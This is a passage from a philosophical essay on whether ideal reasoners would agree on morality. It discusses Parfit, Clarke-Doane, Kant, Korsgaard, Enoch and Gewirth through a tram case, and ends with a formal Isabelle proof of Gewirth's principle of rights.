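2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, so everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to choose these.
4. Nobody has other reasons, such as self-interest or love for a child, that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
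5. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose.

Everyone therefore ought to follow the principles that would make things go best. Parfit added that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, because other people would have stronger objections to any alternative.

Most of the dispute is about steps 4 and 5. Suppose the best principles permit the push. Step 4 then implies that the heavy man has sufficient reason to choose principles under which a stranger may kill him. Parfit can assert this because he holds a value-based theory of reasons, but an egoist would deny it, and on a desire-based theory whether it is true depends on what the man wants. Two ideal reasoners who disagree about where reasons come from will therefore disagree about step 4, even if they both follow the other steps carefully.

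Susan Wolf, one of the critics Parfit answered in the book, questioned step 5. A person might reasonably give up some safety for an assurance that nobody may use her as a means of saving others. If everyone could make that choice, more than one set of principles would pass the Kantian test, and they would conflict over the push. Scanlon objected to the link with his own theory. I might have sufficient reason to accept a heavy burden for strangers and still be reasonable in refusing it, so the principles a person could rationally choose need not match those nobody could reasonably reject.

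Parfit also ruled out, at the start, any appeal to the belief that an act is wrong when working out which principles people could rationally choose, since the argument is meant to explain which acts are wrong. This keeps the argument from being circular, but it prevents Tomas from giving what he regards as the best reason against choosing a principle that permits pushing. Even if he accepts the argument, he and Clara may disagree about which outcomes are best. Tomas may think that one killing makes an outcome worse than several accidental deaths do. So theories that share a formula may still not settle the bridge case.

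### Mathematicians dispute axioms too

Sidgwick and Parfit both treat mathematics as the model of a subject in which reason produces agreement. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane challenges that model in his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He argues that mathematical beliefs have no better claim to be self-evident or provable than moral beliefs (*Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, 2024).

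A mathematical proof shows that a theorem is true if the axioms are true. Moral arguments such as Clara's and Tomas's can do the same, so the contrast has to lie in the axioms. But Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, cites Bertrand Russell's observation that axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply. For example, replacement is a standard axiom of set theory, the study of collections, in which most of mathematics can be stated. It implies that some extremely large collections exist. Hardly anyone finds that obvious, and Clarke-Doane thinks the axiom is plausible because it helps to prove other things people already find plausible. This is closer to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust principles and particular judgements until they fit together, than to deduction from truths that nobody could doubt.

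Some mathematicians also reject standard axioms. Hermann Weyl rejected the least upper bound principle, on which ordinary calculus depends. It states that if a collection contains at least one real number, and some real number is at least as large as everything in the collection, then there is a smallest such number. Edward Nelson even rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Some may object that nobody outside philosophy doubts that one plus one is two, but Clarke-Doane replies that hardly anyone doubts that burning babies for fun is wrong, either. Agreement on these claims doesn't settle the larger disputes. Nelson could accept that one plus one is two and still reject the successor axiom, and Clara and Tomas can both condemn burning babies and still disagree about other moral questions.

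Most people have never heard of these disputes, but Clarke-Doane argues that we should measure disagreement about an axiom only among people who have a view about it. Few mathematicians have a serious view about which axioms are true, since most study what follows from given axioms, and those who have one disagree a good deal. He adds that religion and personal interest distort moral opinions more than mathematical ones, so a dispute about an axiom may be better evidence that it is not self-evident than a dispute about a moral principle would be. This argument is more convincing for set theory than for arithmetic, where dissenters like Nelson are very rare.

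Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, gives a famous example, the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Hugh Woodin has looked for a further axiom that would make the hypothesis true, while other set theorists prefer axioms that make it false. Checking the existing proofs more carefully will not settle this disagreement.

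Paul Horwich defended the usual contrast between mathematics and ethics in a 2025 symposium on Clarke-Doane's book in the journal *Analysis*. He argued that ordinary mathematical beliefs are justified by their part in the best scientific explanations, and that nobody has established a comparable way to justify ethical beliefs. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that modern physics offers no clear line between mathematical and physical things, so Horwich cannot use success in science to pick out a secure part of mathematics. Horwich does seem to have found a real difference, since engineers rely on calculus and have no similar use for the axiom of benevolence. But this difference does not help Sidgwick, because usefulness in science is a different kind of support from self-evidence. If mathematics is secure because of physics, its security does not show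 that reason can simply see that a principle is true.

### Could rival moralities be like rival geometries?

In Euclid's geometry, if two straight lines cross a third and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines must eventually meet, but in hyperbolic geometry, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century, they need not. The angles of a hyperbolic triangle also add up to less than 180 degrees. Aquinas's example of a truth that holds for everyone, that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, is therefore true only of Euclidean triangles.

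If the question is about physical space, at most one of these geometries has the right answer. *Objectivity and Evaluation*, by Clarke-Doane, calls the question misconceived when it is asked about pure mathematics. Each geometry is consistent if the other is, and each is true of its own kind of line. Two geometers who gave different answers would only need to say which kind of line they meant. Pluralists extend this treatment to other parts of mathematics. They hold that there are many kinds of set, and that the continuum hypothesis is true of some and false of others. This would also explain how mathematicians can know about sets, because any consistent axioms they adopted would have described something. Clarke-Doane makes an exception for basic arithmetic, which he thinks is needed even to state what consistency is.

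Clara and Tomas could try the same solution. Like Streumer's two speakers, they could apply the word "permissible" by different tests, so that the push is "permissible-C" by Clara's test but not "permissible-T" by Tomas's. Both could accept this, and neither would be mistaken. But they would still have to decide whether to push, and Clarke-Doane thinks no moral fact could settle that.

Jonas thinks that people who believe in mind-independent mathematical truths can be pluralists, but people who believe in mind-independent moral truths cannot. She imagines Peter, who thinks that people who murder for pleasure should die, and Mary, who thinks that they should spend their lives in prison. A pluralist might say that each view is true in its own "moral universe", and Jonas asks what such a universe could be. If it is the values of a particular culture, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes,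 which moral realists deny. If it is a complete set of moral facts, realists hold that only one such set is correct. Her second reply comes close to assuming what pluralists dispute. Jonas also argues that people use moral language to coordinate their actions in the one actual world, so they cannot accept rival systems side by side. The need to coordinate is a good reason for a society to settle on one set of rules, but a weaker reason to think the others false, since drivers can agree on a side of the road without believing that the other side is incorrect.

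In the 2025 symposium, Sarah McGrath suggested that a realist could instead deny that morality has rivals with an equal claim to the role. Some philosophers think this about consciousness, and so deny that there could be a slightly different property, consciousness-star, that fills the role equally well. If wrongness were like that too, at most one of "permissible-C" and "permissible-T" would be real permissibility. Clarke-Doane replies that on the theories of properties many realists hold, nearly every predicate has a corresponding property, which makes rivals easy to find. McGrath's proposal would save a single moral truth, but Clara and Tomas would still need a way to find out which of them had it.

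Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a form of realism on which two communities could use "good" for different properties and both speak truly. They might still disagree about which property is more natural, meaning that it marks a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that this realism is easy to defend but doubts that naturalness would help anyone choose. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. Suppose all the foods one community calls tasty contain a particular chemical element. That community's word might mark a deeper division in nature, but nobody would conclude that its members had better taste. Similarly, Tomas could admit that "saves the most lives" is a simpler property than his own and still see no reason to push the man.

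Some communities may only appear to disagree. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, examines theories on which the meanings of people's words depend partly on what would make their beliefs mostly true or rational. On such theories, ancient Egyptians and Aztecs who differed over human sacrifice may have had different concepts, so that neither was denying what the other believed. Dogramaci uses this to defend moral realism, because apparent disagreement with distant communities would then be no evidence that our own moral beliefs are false. But he has no doubt that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman. Clara and Tomas speak the same language and argue about the same push, so they are more like colleagues than like Egyptians and Aztecs.

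Clarke-Doane thinks that pluralism works for geometry but not for practical questions. Two geometers can each use their own concept of a line, but two people deciding together whether to push the man cannot both push him and leave him alone. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, asks why having to choose should rule out pluralism. Someone can choose without believing that the choice fits reality better than the alternative. If Tomas were a pluralist, he could refuse to push the man, and try to stop Clara from pushing him, while admitting that her concept of permissibility describes the case as accurately as his own.

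## Kant and Korsgaard: duties that follow from being a rational agent

Sidgwick and Parfit looked for principles that a careful reasoner could see to be true. Immanuel Kant argued that anyone who reasons about how to act is already subject to a moral law, because of what such reasoning involves. If he was right, Clara and Tomas are committed to the same basic principle, whatever else they believe or want.

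### Why the law cannot depend on what anyone wants

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, usually known as the *Groundwork*), starts from a contrast between things and agents. A falling stone follows a law of nature without having any idea of it, whereas a rational being can act on its idea of a law, that is, on a principle. Kant calls this ability the will.

Some principles only tell people how to get what they want. A student who wants to pass an exam should study, but one who stops caring about the exam can stop studying. Kant calls such principles hypothetical imperatives. Moral duties do not lapse this way. A debtor who stops caring about honesty still owes the money. A moral law must therefore be a categorical imperative, a command that applies to people whatever they want. Kant infers that its content cannot come from wealth, health or any other object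 of desire. Only the form of a law remains, which is that it holds for everyone. He concludes that people should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, stating both an act and its purpose.

Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, quotes Bernard Williams on Kant's conception of moral objectivity. A moral demand is objective in this sense if nobody can be a rational agent without accepting it, so it need not be part of the fabric of the world any more than the rules of logic are. Williams found the idea intelligible but thought Kant was wrong that morality fits it.

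An egoist could accept much of Kant's argument and propose the law that each person should pursue their own interests. That principle also applies to everyone. To exclude it, Kant has to show that nobody can consistently *will* that everyone act on it.

### The lying promise

Kant describes a man who needs money and knows that he will not be able to repay a loan. The man also knows that nobody will lend him anything unless he firmly promises to repay it by a certain date. Kant's test has three steps:

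1. The man states his maxim: "When I need money, I will promise to repay it, although I know I can't, in order to get a loan."
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money does the same.
3. He asks whether he could act on his maxim in that world without contradiction. He could not, because lenders would no longer believe such promises, and a promise that nobody believes will not get him a loan.

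Kant objects that the man relies on other people to be honest and makes an exception for himself. The objection holds even if the man would enjoy living in that world, and even though one more lie will hardly affect anyone's trust or help to bring that world about.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction this is. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) distinguishes three readings. On the logical reading, promising would not exist in the imagined world, so nobody could make a false promise. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with purposes that all rational beings have by nature. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, the act would no longer achieve the man's purpose.

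The logical reading has trouble with murder, because killing would still be possible if everyone killed. The practical reading can explain why it is wrong to kill a rival candidate to get and keep a job, since if everyone did this, somebody would kill the winner too. It does less well with revenge, because a man who wants his enemy dead and does not care what happens afterwards could achieve his purpose even if everyone took revenge.

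Olson uses the practical reading to turn the lying promise into a formal proof. The proof needs rules about willing, such as the rule that nobody rationally wills both a thing and its opposite, and three assumptions: somebody else wants money too, a promise gets a loan only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The last assumption is much too strong, since banks lend every day even though some borrowers lie. It also makes the second step of Kant's test unnecessary. If one false promise destroyed all belief in promises, the man's own lie would defeat his purpose, and he wouldn't need to imagine anyone copying it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies, and suggests that a better logic would include words like "few" and "most". The proof would then depend on how many lies it takes to stop people lending.

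### Contradictions in conception and in the will

The lying promise involves a *contradiction in conception*, because nobody can coherently conceive of a world in which everyone acts on the maxim and it still works. A rational agent can easily conceive of everyone acting on certain other maxims, but supposedly cannot will it. Kant's example of this *contradiction in the will* is a comfortable man who decides never to help anyone. He can imagine a world in which nobody helps anyone else, but if he willed it, he would be giving up help he may need himself.

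The premises of Olson's formal version are that nobody can live without some help from others, at least in infancy or illness, and that nobody can will anything without being alive. Someone who wills a world without help therefore wills both to be alive and not to be. Kantians say that contradictions in conception give rise to perfect duties, which forbid an act outright, such as making a lying promise. They say that contradictions in the will give rise to imperfect duties, which leave some choice about how and when to fulfil them, so the comfortable man only has to help some people some of the time.

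Sidgwick objected that a strong man who weighs his chances may think he has more to gain than to lose from a world without charity. He has already survived infancy and may accept the remaining risks. A Kantian can reply that he does not know what will happen to him. Olson elsewhere makes a similar argument, that a person can never be sure that nobody else is after the same job. But ideal reasoners know all the non-moral facts. If the strong man knew that he would stay rich and healthy until he died suddenly in his sleep, it is hard to see what would stop him from willing that nobody help anyone from now on. Another ideal reasoner who expected a long illness could not will this, so the two might reach different conclusions from the same test.

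### Hooker and Kim's generalization principle

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, restate Kant's test in terms of reasons. They wanted ethical rules that programmers could defend without appealing to moral intuitions. On their account, everyone who acts has an *action plan* of the form "if these reasons apply, do this." Whether reasoning is good does not depend on who is doing it, so if I think certain reasons justify my act, I must think they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. They derive the generalization principle from this. The principle requires that I can rationally believe my reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted as I do.

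In their example, a customer sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras nearby. He steals one because he would like a new watch and can get away with it. In symbols, his plan has to meet this condition:

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

C(a) means that the reasons apply to the customer, and A(a) means that he steals. The last part means that everyone to whom the reasons apply also steals. P means that all of this is physically possible at once, and ◇ means that the customer can rationally believe it is. He can't, because if everyone in his position stole, the shop would lock up the watches and he could no longer get away with it.

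The formula separates what people can know by reasoning from what they have to investigate. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) say in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that we know from moral theory that the theft is permissible only if the condition is true. Whether it is true is an empirical question, which someone might investigate by asking shop owners what they would do about widespread theft. If Clara and Tomas tested the same plan against the same facts, they would get the same result. But the result can depend on facts that seem morally irrelevant. Suppose an orchard's owner lives abroad and never checks on it, and the trees bear far more apples than passers-by could eat. Everyone could steal apples there and get away with it. Hooker and Kim can say that passing the test does not prove an act right, since they also have principles about autonomy and utility.

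Hooker and Kim derive the principle from the claim that whoever chooses an act for certain reasons is choosing it for everyone who has those reasons. A thief could also question this derivation. He might agree that his reasons would justify anyone else in stealing and still be glad that most people don't steal, just as a poker player can think that her opponent would be right to call her bluff and still hope that he folds. Thinking that other people would be justified in stealing is different from deciding that they will steal, and the thief's plan fails only if they actually steal.

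### Harmless plans that fail and wrong ones that pass

Suppose Clara plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty court did the same, the courts would be full. Clara's plan therefore fails in the same way as the theft, although she is doing nothing wrong.

A Kantian can say that this misdescribes Clara's plan. She would play on Tuesdays if the courts were free then, so her plan is to play when she finds a free court. Everyone could do that, because people who found the courts full would wait or go home. This seems right about tennis, but some harmless plans are harder to defend this way. A runner who plans to train longer than any of her rivals in order to beat them has a plan that her rivals could not all carry out too. Describing it more generally, as doing whatever gives her an advantage over them, does not help.

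Wrong plans can pass the test if they are specific enough. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who has no emergency but uses his siren to get through heavy traffic because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Few ambulance drivers are ever in exactly this position, so if all of them did the same, the city would hardly notice and he could still get away with it. Hooker and Kim reply that an action plan must include only the reasons the driver really treats as necessary. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time for something important. If all drivers used their sirens for that reason, the city would start checking on them, so the plan fails.

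This deals with a driver who leaves out his real reasons, but not with one whose real reasons are peculiar. Suppose a second driver would never use the siren for his children, or for anything except appointments with this particular boss. His narrow plan is then his real one, and it passes the test. It would be strange if his obsession with his boss allowed him to misuse an ambulance. We could insist that the difference between bosses and children is irrelevant, but we would then need to know which differences are relevant. Olson mentions a similar problem about descriptions. A murderer could truthfully describe his act as destroying a collection of cells, and the test might then permit it. Olson concedes that choosing the right description may still take moral judgement.

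The test does not help much in the bridge case. Clara's plan is to push someone in front of a tram when nothing else will save five people. If everyone did this, it would still stop the trams, although people might be more careful about standing on bridges. Everyone could also follow Tomas's plan of never killing an innocent person, even to save others. So the test permits both plans and gives Tomas no support for his claim that Clara's act is wrong. He could appeal to Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle, which forbids interfering with other people's action plans. Death would interfere with nearly all of the heavy man's plans. But Kim and colleagues also apply this principle to a driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian. If failing to act can violate someone's autonomy, then letting the tram kill the five may violate theirs, and neither choice on the bridge is clearly permissible.

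### Hegel's charge of emptiness

G. W. F. Hegel thought that a test of this kind could never tell people what their duties are. Kausar explains in *Hegel's Empty Formalism Critique of Kant's Moral Theory* that Hegel believed Kant could derive duties from non-contradiction alone only by assuming principles that already had content. Hegel criticized Kant's example of someone holding money for an owner who has died and left no record of the deposit. Kant argued that if everyone kept such money, nobody would make deposits. Hegel asked what is contradictory about a world without deposits, or even without property. People who already think that property should exist will object to such a world, but that belief is what Kant needed to justify.

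In an early paper on the universal law test, Korsgaard replied that the contradiction is a practical one, between the imagined world and the agent's own purpose. A man who steals a watch wants to keep it as his own, so he needs other people to respect property while he does not. We can see this without assuming that property is good. The reply is less effective against someone who shoplifts because he wants to abolish property, since he would welcome everyone doing the same.

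Freyenhagen, in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, compares Kantians and Hegelians to heavyweight boxers who trade punches without a knockout. Kantians seem to have shown that Kant's universalizability test excludes some maxims, but they find it harder to show that it excludes the right ones without relying on moral judgements about how to describe each case.

### From reflection to the value of humanity

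In her Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), Korsgaard accepts part of the charge of emptiness. She distinguishes two principles Kant treated as one. The categorical imperative, as she uses the term, requires people to act only on maxims they can will as laws. The moral law requires them to act only on maxims that all rational beings could agree to follow together in a workable system.

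Korsgaard's argument for the categorical imperative begins with self-consciousness. She thinks other animals simply act on their desires, but human beings can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. They need a principle to answer this question. If something outside the will imposed the principle, the will would not be free, and she follows Kant in counting a person's own desires as outside it. So a free will must give itself a law, which is all the categorical imperative requires, and nothing determines in advance which law that must be.

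But a person could adopt a law of acting on her strongest desire at the moment, or an egoist's law that covers only the interests of her own life. Korsgaard agrees that the argument so far excludes neither. To reach the moral law, people must think of themselves as members of a community of all rational beings, and Korsgaard has to explain why they should.

Korsgaard first argues that the law people adopt depends on their *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Someone may be a parent, a friend, a psychiatrist and a member of a religion. Each identity gives her reasons to do some things and forbids others. A psychiatrist, for example, must not repeat what her patients tell her. If she broke the rules of an identity that matters deeply to her, she would no longer be who she is, which Korsgaard thinks can be as bad as death.

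Not all identities are admirable. In comments published with the lectures, G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who feels bound to kill when his code of honour requires it. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso has an obligation to keep the code, but that if he reflected far enough, he would discover a deeper obligation to give up the role.

He would discover the value of humanity. People can give up most of their identities, but they always need some, because without any they would have no reasons and could not act. They have this need because they are human, which for Korsgaard means being an animal that needs reasons to act. So if Clara takes her reasons as a friend or a daughter seriously, she must also value the humanity from which those reasons ultimately come. Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all."

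This step is open to doubt. A patient values his medicine only because he is ill, but he does not have to value his illness. Similarly, Clara might value her friendships and admit that she would have no use for them if she were not a reflective animal, yet be indifferent to being one. Korsgaard could reply that humanity does more than create a need, because it is the capacity by which Clara gives things their value. But Korsgaard would then have to explain why whatever gives value must itself be valuable.

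Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Clara must value her own humanity and that the heavy man must value his. Korsgaard also concludes that human beings are valuable, so Clara must value his humanity too. She defends this step later in the lectures by arguing that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If Tomas is hurting a stranger and the stranger asks how he would like it if someone did that to him, Tomas can't hear this as mere noise. He understands that the stranger has a reason to object, and that he would have the same reason in the stranger's place. Korsgaard thinks this already gives him a reason to stop.

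But people often understand a reason without sharing it. Someone selling a house understands why the buyer wants a lower price, but does not think this is a reason to lower it. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel 2023) explores a different route, from Fichte and Hegel. On this view, being an agent involves agents recognising one another, so nobody begins with only their own humanity to value. This would remove the gap between valuing one's own humanity and valuing other people's if recognising people meant respecting them. However, a swindler has to recognise that his victim has beliefs and reasons of her own in order to deceive her, and he does not respect her.

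Korsgaard says she will have little to say about the content of people's obligations. If her argument works, Clara and Tomas must both value the humanity of all six people. Clara may conclude from this that she should save as many of them as she can, and Tomas may conclude that nobody may use the heavy man to stop a tram.

### Could someone refuse to be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Gewirth's proof and Michael Smith's later work are also constitutivist. David Enoch objected to all such theories in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). The rules of chess determine how a knight moves, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. Enoch imagined a *shmagent*, who resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he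 is not really acting, he can answer, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." He is happy to perform "shmactions" and wants to know why he should be an agent instead. Enoch argued that if there is a reason, it can't come from the nature of agency, so constitutivism leaves out something important.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, playing chess, like every other activity people take up or abandon on purpose, is one way of being an agent. Second, people can stop playing chess while they decide whether it is worth playing, but they cannot stop being agents while they decide whether to be agents, because only agents weigh reasons. So when the shmagent asks for a reason, he is already acting as an agent. Even a person considering suicide is looking for a good enough reason. Creatures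 that really are indifferent to reasons could exist, but they would not be raising an objection even if they repeated the shmagent's words.

Enoch suggested that even if nobody can leave the game of agency, someone might still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero replies that a person who only pretends to play chess is not playing chess, but a person who pretends to be an agent is doing something on purpose and so is an agent.

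In a later paper, Enoch argued that it does not matter whether anyone could consistently be a shmagent. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that philosophers should write only books. She may be inconsistent, but her argument could still be good, and other people who write papers would have to answer it. Agents can likewise ask whether they should obey the norms of agency. Ferrero's reply does seem to defeat a shmagent who criticizes agency from outside. But a prisoner who cannot leave may still ask whether the prison's rules are fair, and Ferrero allows that an agent could raise doubts about agency from within.

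Ferrero also leaves open which norms follow from being an agent. He relies on a broad idea of agency as the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, which Clara and Tomas both already have. To bring them to agreement, a constitutivist needs a more specific aim that all agents must have. J. David Velleman proposed that everyone who acts is trying to behave in a way that makes sense to them, given their motives and character. Clark objects that even if every action has such an aim, there may be no single aim that all agents share. Everyone who searches for something wants to find it, but one person is looking for her keys and another for his dog. Clark adds that even if all agents did aim to understand themselves, what makes sense for each of them could still depend on what they happen to want. Pushing the man might make sense to Clara, who wants above all to save lives, but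 not to Tomas.

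## Gewirth's proof of human rights and its check by computer

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought morality could be proved without an aim that everyone who acts must share, such as the one Velleman proposed. Whatever people aim at, they need certain things to act successfully, and in *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that this need commits every agent to respecting the rights of every other agent. If he was right, Clara and Tomas would contradict themselves by denying each other's rights, even if they had entirely different purposes.

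Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires people to "act in accord with the generic rights" of their recipients as well as their own. Recipients are the people an action affects. Generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being, called generic because every kind of action requires both.

### From having a purpose to claiming a right

Suppose Clara is planting tomatoes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument in roughly these steps, each of which she is supposed to accept from her own point of view:

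1. I am doing this voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this purpose or any other, so they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
7. Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth uses "good" to mean only that Clara thinks her purpose worth achieving, by whatever standard she uses. A burglar regards a successful burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice, so threats, deception and addiction can take it away. Well-being includes life, health and food, without which people can hardly act. It also includes whatever preserves their ability to act, such as not being the victim of theft or broken promises, and whatever increases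 it, such as education and self-esteem.

A tomato grower and a mountaineer need different tools, but both need to be alive and able to choose. It is less convincing that every agent needs education or income, since a hermit might achieve everything he wants without either. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, asks why a prudent agent should claim rights to what agents in general need instead of what her own projects need. One reason might be that the tomato grower could give up gardening, and a right to tomato seeds would then be useless to her.

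Clara first claims a right to freedom and well-being to protect her own interests, so Gewirth calls the claim prudential. It becomes a moral claim when she extends it to everyone. Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, explains why she has to. Suppose Clara says she has the right because she is a doctor. She would then have to say she would lack it if she had never studied medicine. But she would still be an agent, and if the earlier steps are correct, no agent can deny having the right without self-contradiction. So her right cannot depend on her profession, or on anything else she could lack while still being an agent. Being an agent must be enough, so she has to accept that Tomas, who is also an agent, has the right too. This argument is hard to resist if Clara really does have to claim a right in the first place.

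### What "dialectically necessary" means

Gewirth argues that Clara must *accept* that she has rights, given judgements she already makes whenever she acts. He does not argue that she has rights because she is an agent, which would derive a conclusion about what people ought to do from a fact about her. A principle is dialectically necessary for agents if any agent who rejects it contradicts the claim to be an agent. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld calls such a principle a strict requirement of an agent's understanding of herself.

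Strictly, Gewirth's conclusion is that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, which is not quite the same as all agents having them. He replied that people ought to do what they are rationally justified in thinking they ought to do, and that no justification is better than when logic requires the belief. If the rest of the argument works, it is impressive even without this reply, because all ideal reasoners who act would converge on one moral principle, whether or not anything apart from their own commitments made it true.

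The principle would still not settle some hard cases. It requires people to help others who cannot secure their own freedom and well-being, if they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. When rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whatever is more necessary for action, so saving a life matters more than protecting a wallet. But all six people in the tram case could lose their lives, so Clara and Tomas cannot determine from this ranking alone whether a bystander may push the man.

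It is also unclear how a proof about agents can establish *human* rights, since newborn babies do not act on purposes. Gewirth thought that beings who are nearly agents have rights in proportion to how close they come. Beyleveld disagrees, because he thinks generic rights are rights their holders can waive, and only an agent can waive anything. He argues instead for protecting babies and dogs as a precaution. Clara can observe how others behave but cannot know directly which of them are agents, and wrongly treating an agent as a mere thing would violate the principle. She therefore has duties even to beings that probably are not agents, and these duties are stronger the more a being resembles an agent.

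### Does needing something give anyone a right to it?

Critics have mostly objected to the step from what Clara needs to what other people ought to do. Alasdair MacIntyre accepted that agents need freedom and well-being but denied that needing something amounts to having a right to it. Gewirth did argue for this step, and Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a handout for an ethics course, presents his argument as a proof by contradiction. If Clara denies that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she must think that they may take them away. She must then accept that it is permissible for her not to have them, which contradicts her judgement that she must have them.

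Suppose a ship sinks, and Clara and Tomas both swim towards a plank that can hold only one of them. Clara thinks "I must have it", because she will drown without it. She can also think that Tomas may try to reach it first, since he needs it as much as she does. In thinking this she has not accepted drowning, and she will still fight him for the plank. Her first judgement is about what her own purposes require, and her second is about what Tomas is permitted to do. They conflict only if "I must have it" already means that other people have a duty to let her have it.

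Gewirth replied that rights can have different bases. Legal rights rest on law, and prudential rights on the agent's own interests. This lets Clara use the word "right", but it makes the final generalisation much less useful. Tomas can agree that, from Clara's point of view, everyone should leave the plank to her, and add that, from his, everyone should leave it to him. He has then treated all agents alike but still has no reason to let go.

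Beyleveld tries to close the gap by starting with what Clara herself ought to do. She must accept that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency, unless she is willing to let her ability to act be damaged. She may risk her life or even end it, so long as she understands what this means for her purposes. But she may be unable to defend these conditions if Tomas interferes. Beyleveld concludes that she must think Tomas ought not to interfere against her will, and ought to help her when he can and she cannot manage alone. A critic can reply that this only gives Clara a reason to stop Tomas, because what she ought to do for her purposes does not determine what he ought to do.

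Beyleveld also argues that some people must accept Gewirth's principle even if this reply is correct. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. He argues that anyone who accepts this must treat other people's need for freedom and well-being like their own, and so must grant everyone the generic rights. This argument might help a judge who interprets human rights treaties, but it gives an egoist no reason to accept the declaration.

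Beyleveld thinks the same argument can be turned against the egoist. If Clara happens to be impartial, she takes the same attitude to Tomas's needs as she must take to her own, and so she has to grant him the generic rights. Since impartiality only extends her attitude from her needs to his, Beyleveld concludes that the attitude must already have amounted to a claim of rights. He says that this refutes all scepticism about the step from needs to rights. The argument seems to overlook who has the duty. Clara's attitude to her own needs is that *she* ought to protect them. If she extends it to Tomas's needs, she will think that she ought to protect those too. Tomas then appears to have a right, because she has a duty that benefits him. In her own case she has both the duty and the benefit, so nothing follows about what Tomas must do.

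Korsgaard similarly complained that Gewirth treats each person's reasons as private. In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld calls this charge unfounded and says that Korsgaard's own argument for public reasons is unnecessary. But in the plank example, Gewirth does seem to need some argument that Clara's reasons are also reasons for Tomas. Bernard Williams doubted that people with projects of their own must reason as agents in general. Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, answers that nobody can be a particular agent without being an agent. That is true, but Clara can admit that she is an agent and still care only about her own agency.

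Gewirth's defenders often say that his critics have misunderstood him. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* makes this complaint about both MacIntyre and Williams. Some critics probably did misunderstand him, since the full argument is long and technical. Writing down every premise and checking each step is one way to find out.

### Putting the argument into Isabelle

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, called for a formal proof of Gewirth's principle because he hoped the principle could constrain artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can reason and act on purposes at least as well as people. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) supplied one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* and added a stronger version in April 2019. They used the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows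 from the axioms and earlier lines.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first needed a logic that could express obligations. The simplest ones fail when somebody has violated a duty. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) applies one to some rules about personal data and a case in which somebody has broken them, and derives the absurd conclusion that someone ought to kill Mary. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones in which an obligation can depend on circumstances. In this logic, O⟨φ | σ⟩ means that φ ought to be the case given σ.

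They combined it with David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I" and "here". The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use truth in every such context to represent dialectical necessity, because Gewirth's premises are supposed to be true from every agent's point of view. They call this a priori truth and write it □ᴰ. The theorem they proved, which holds in every context, is:

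∀x. PPA x → RightTo x FWB

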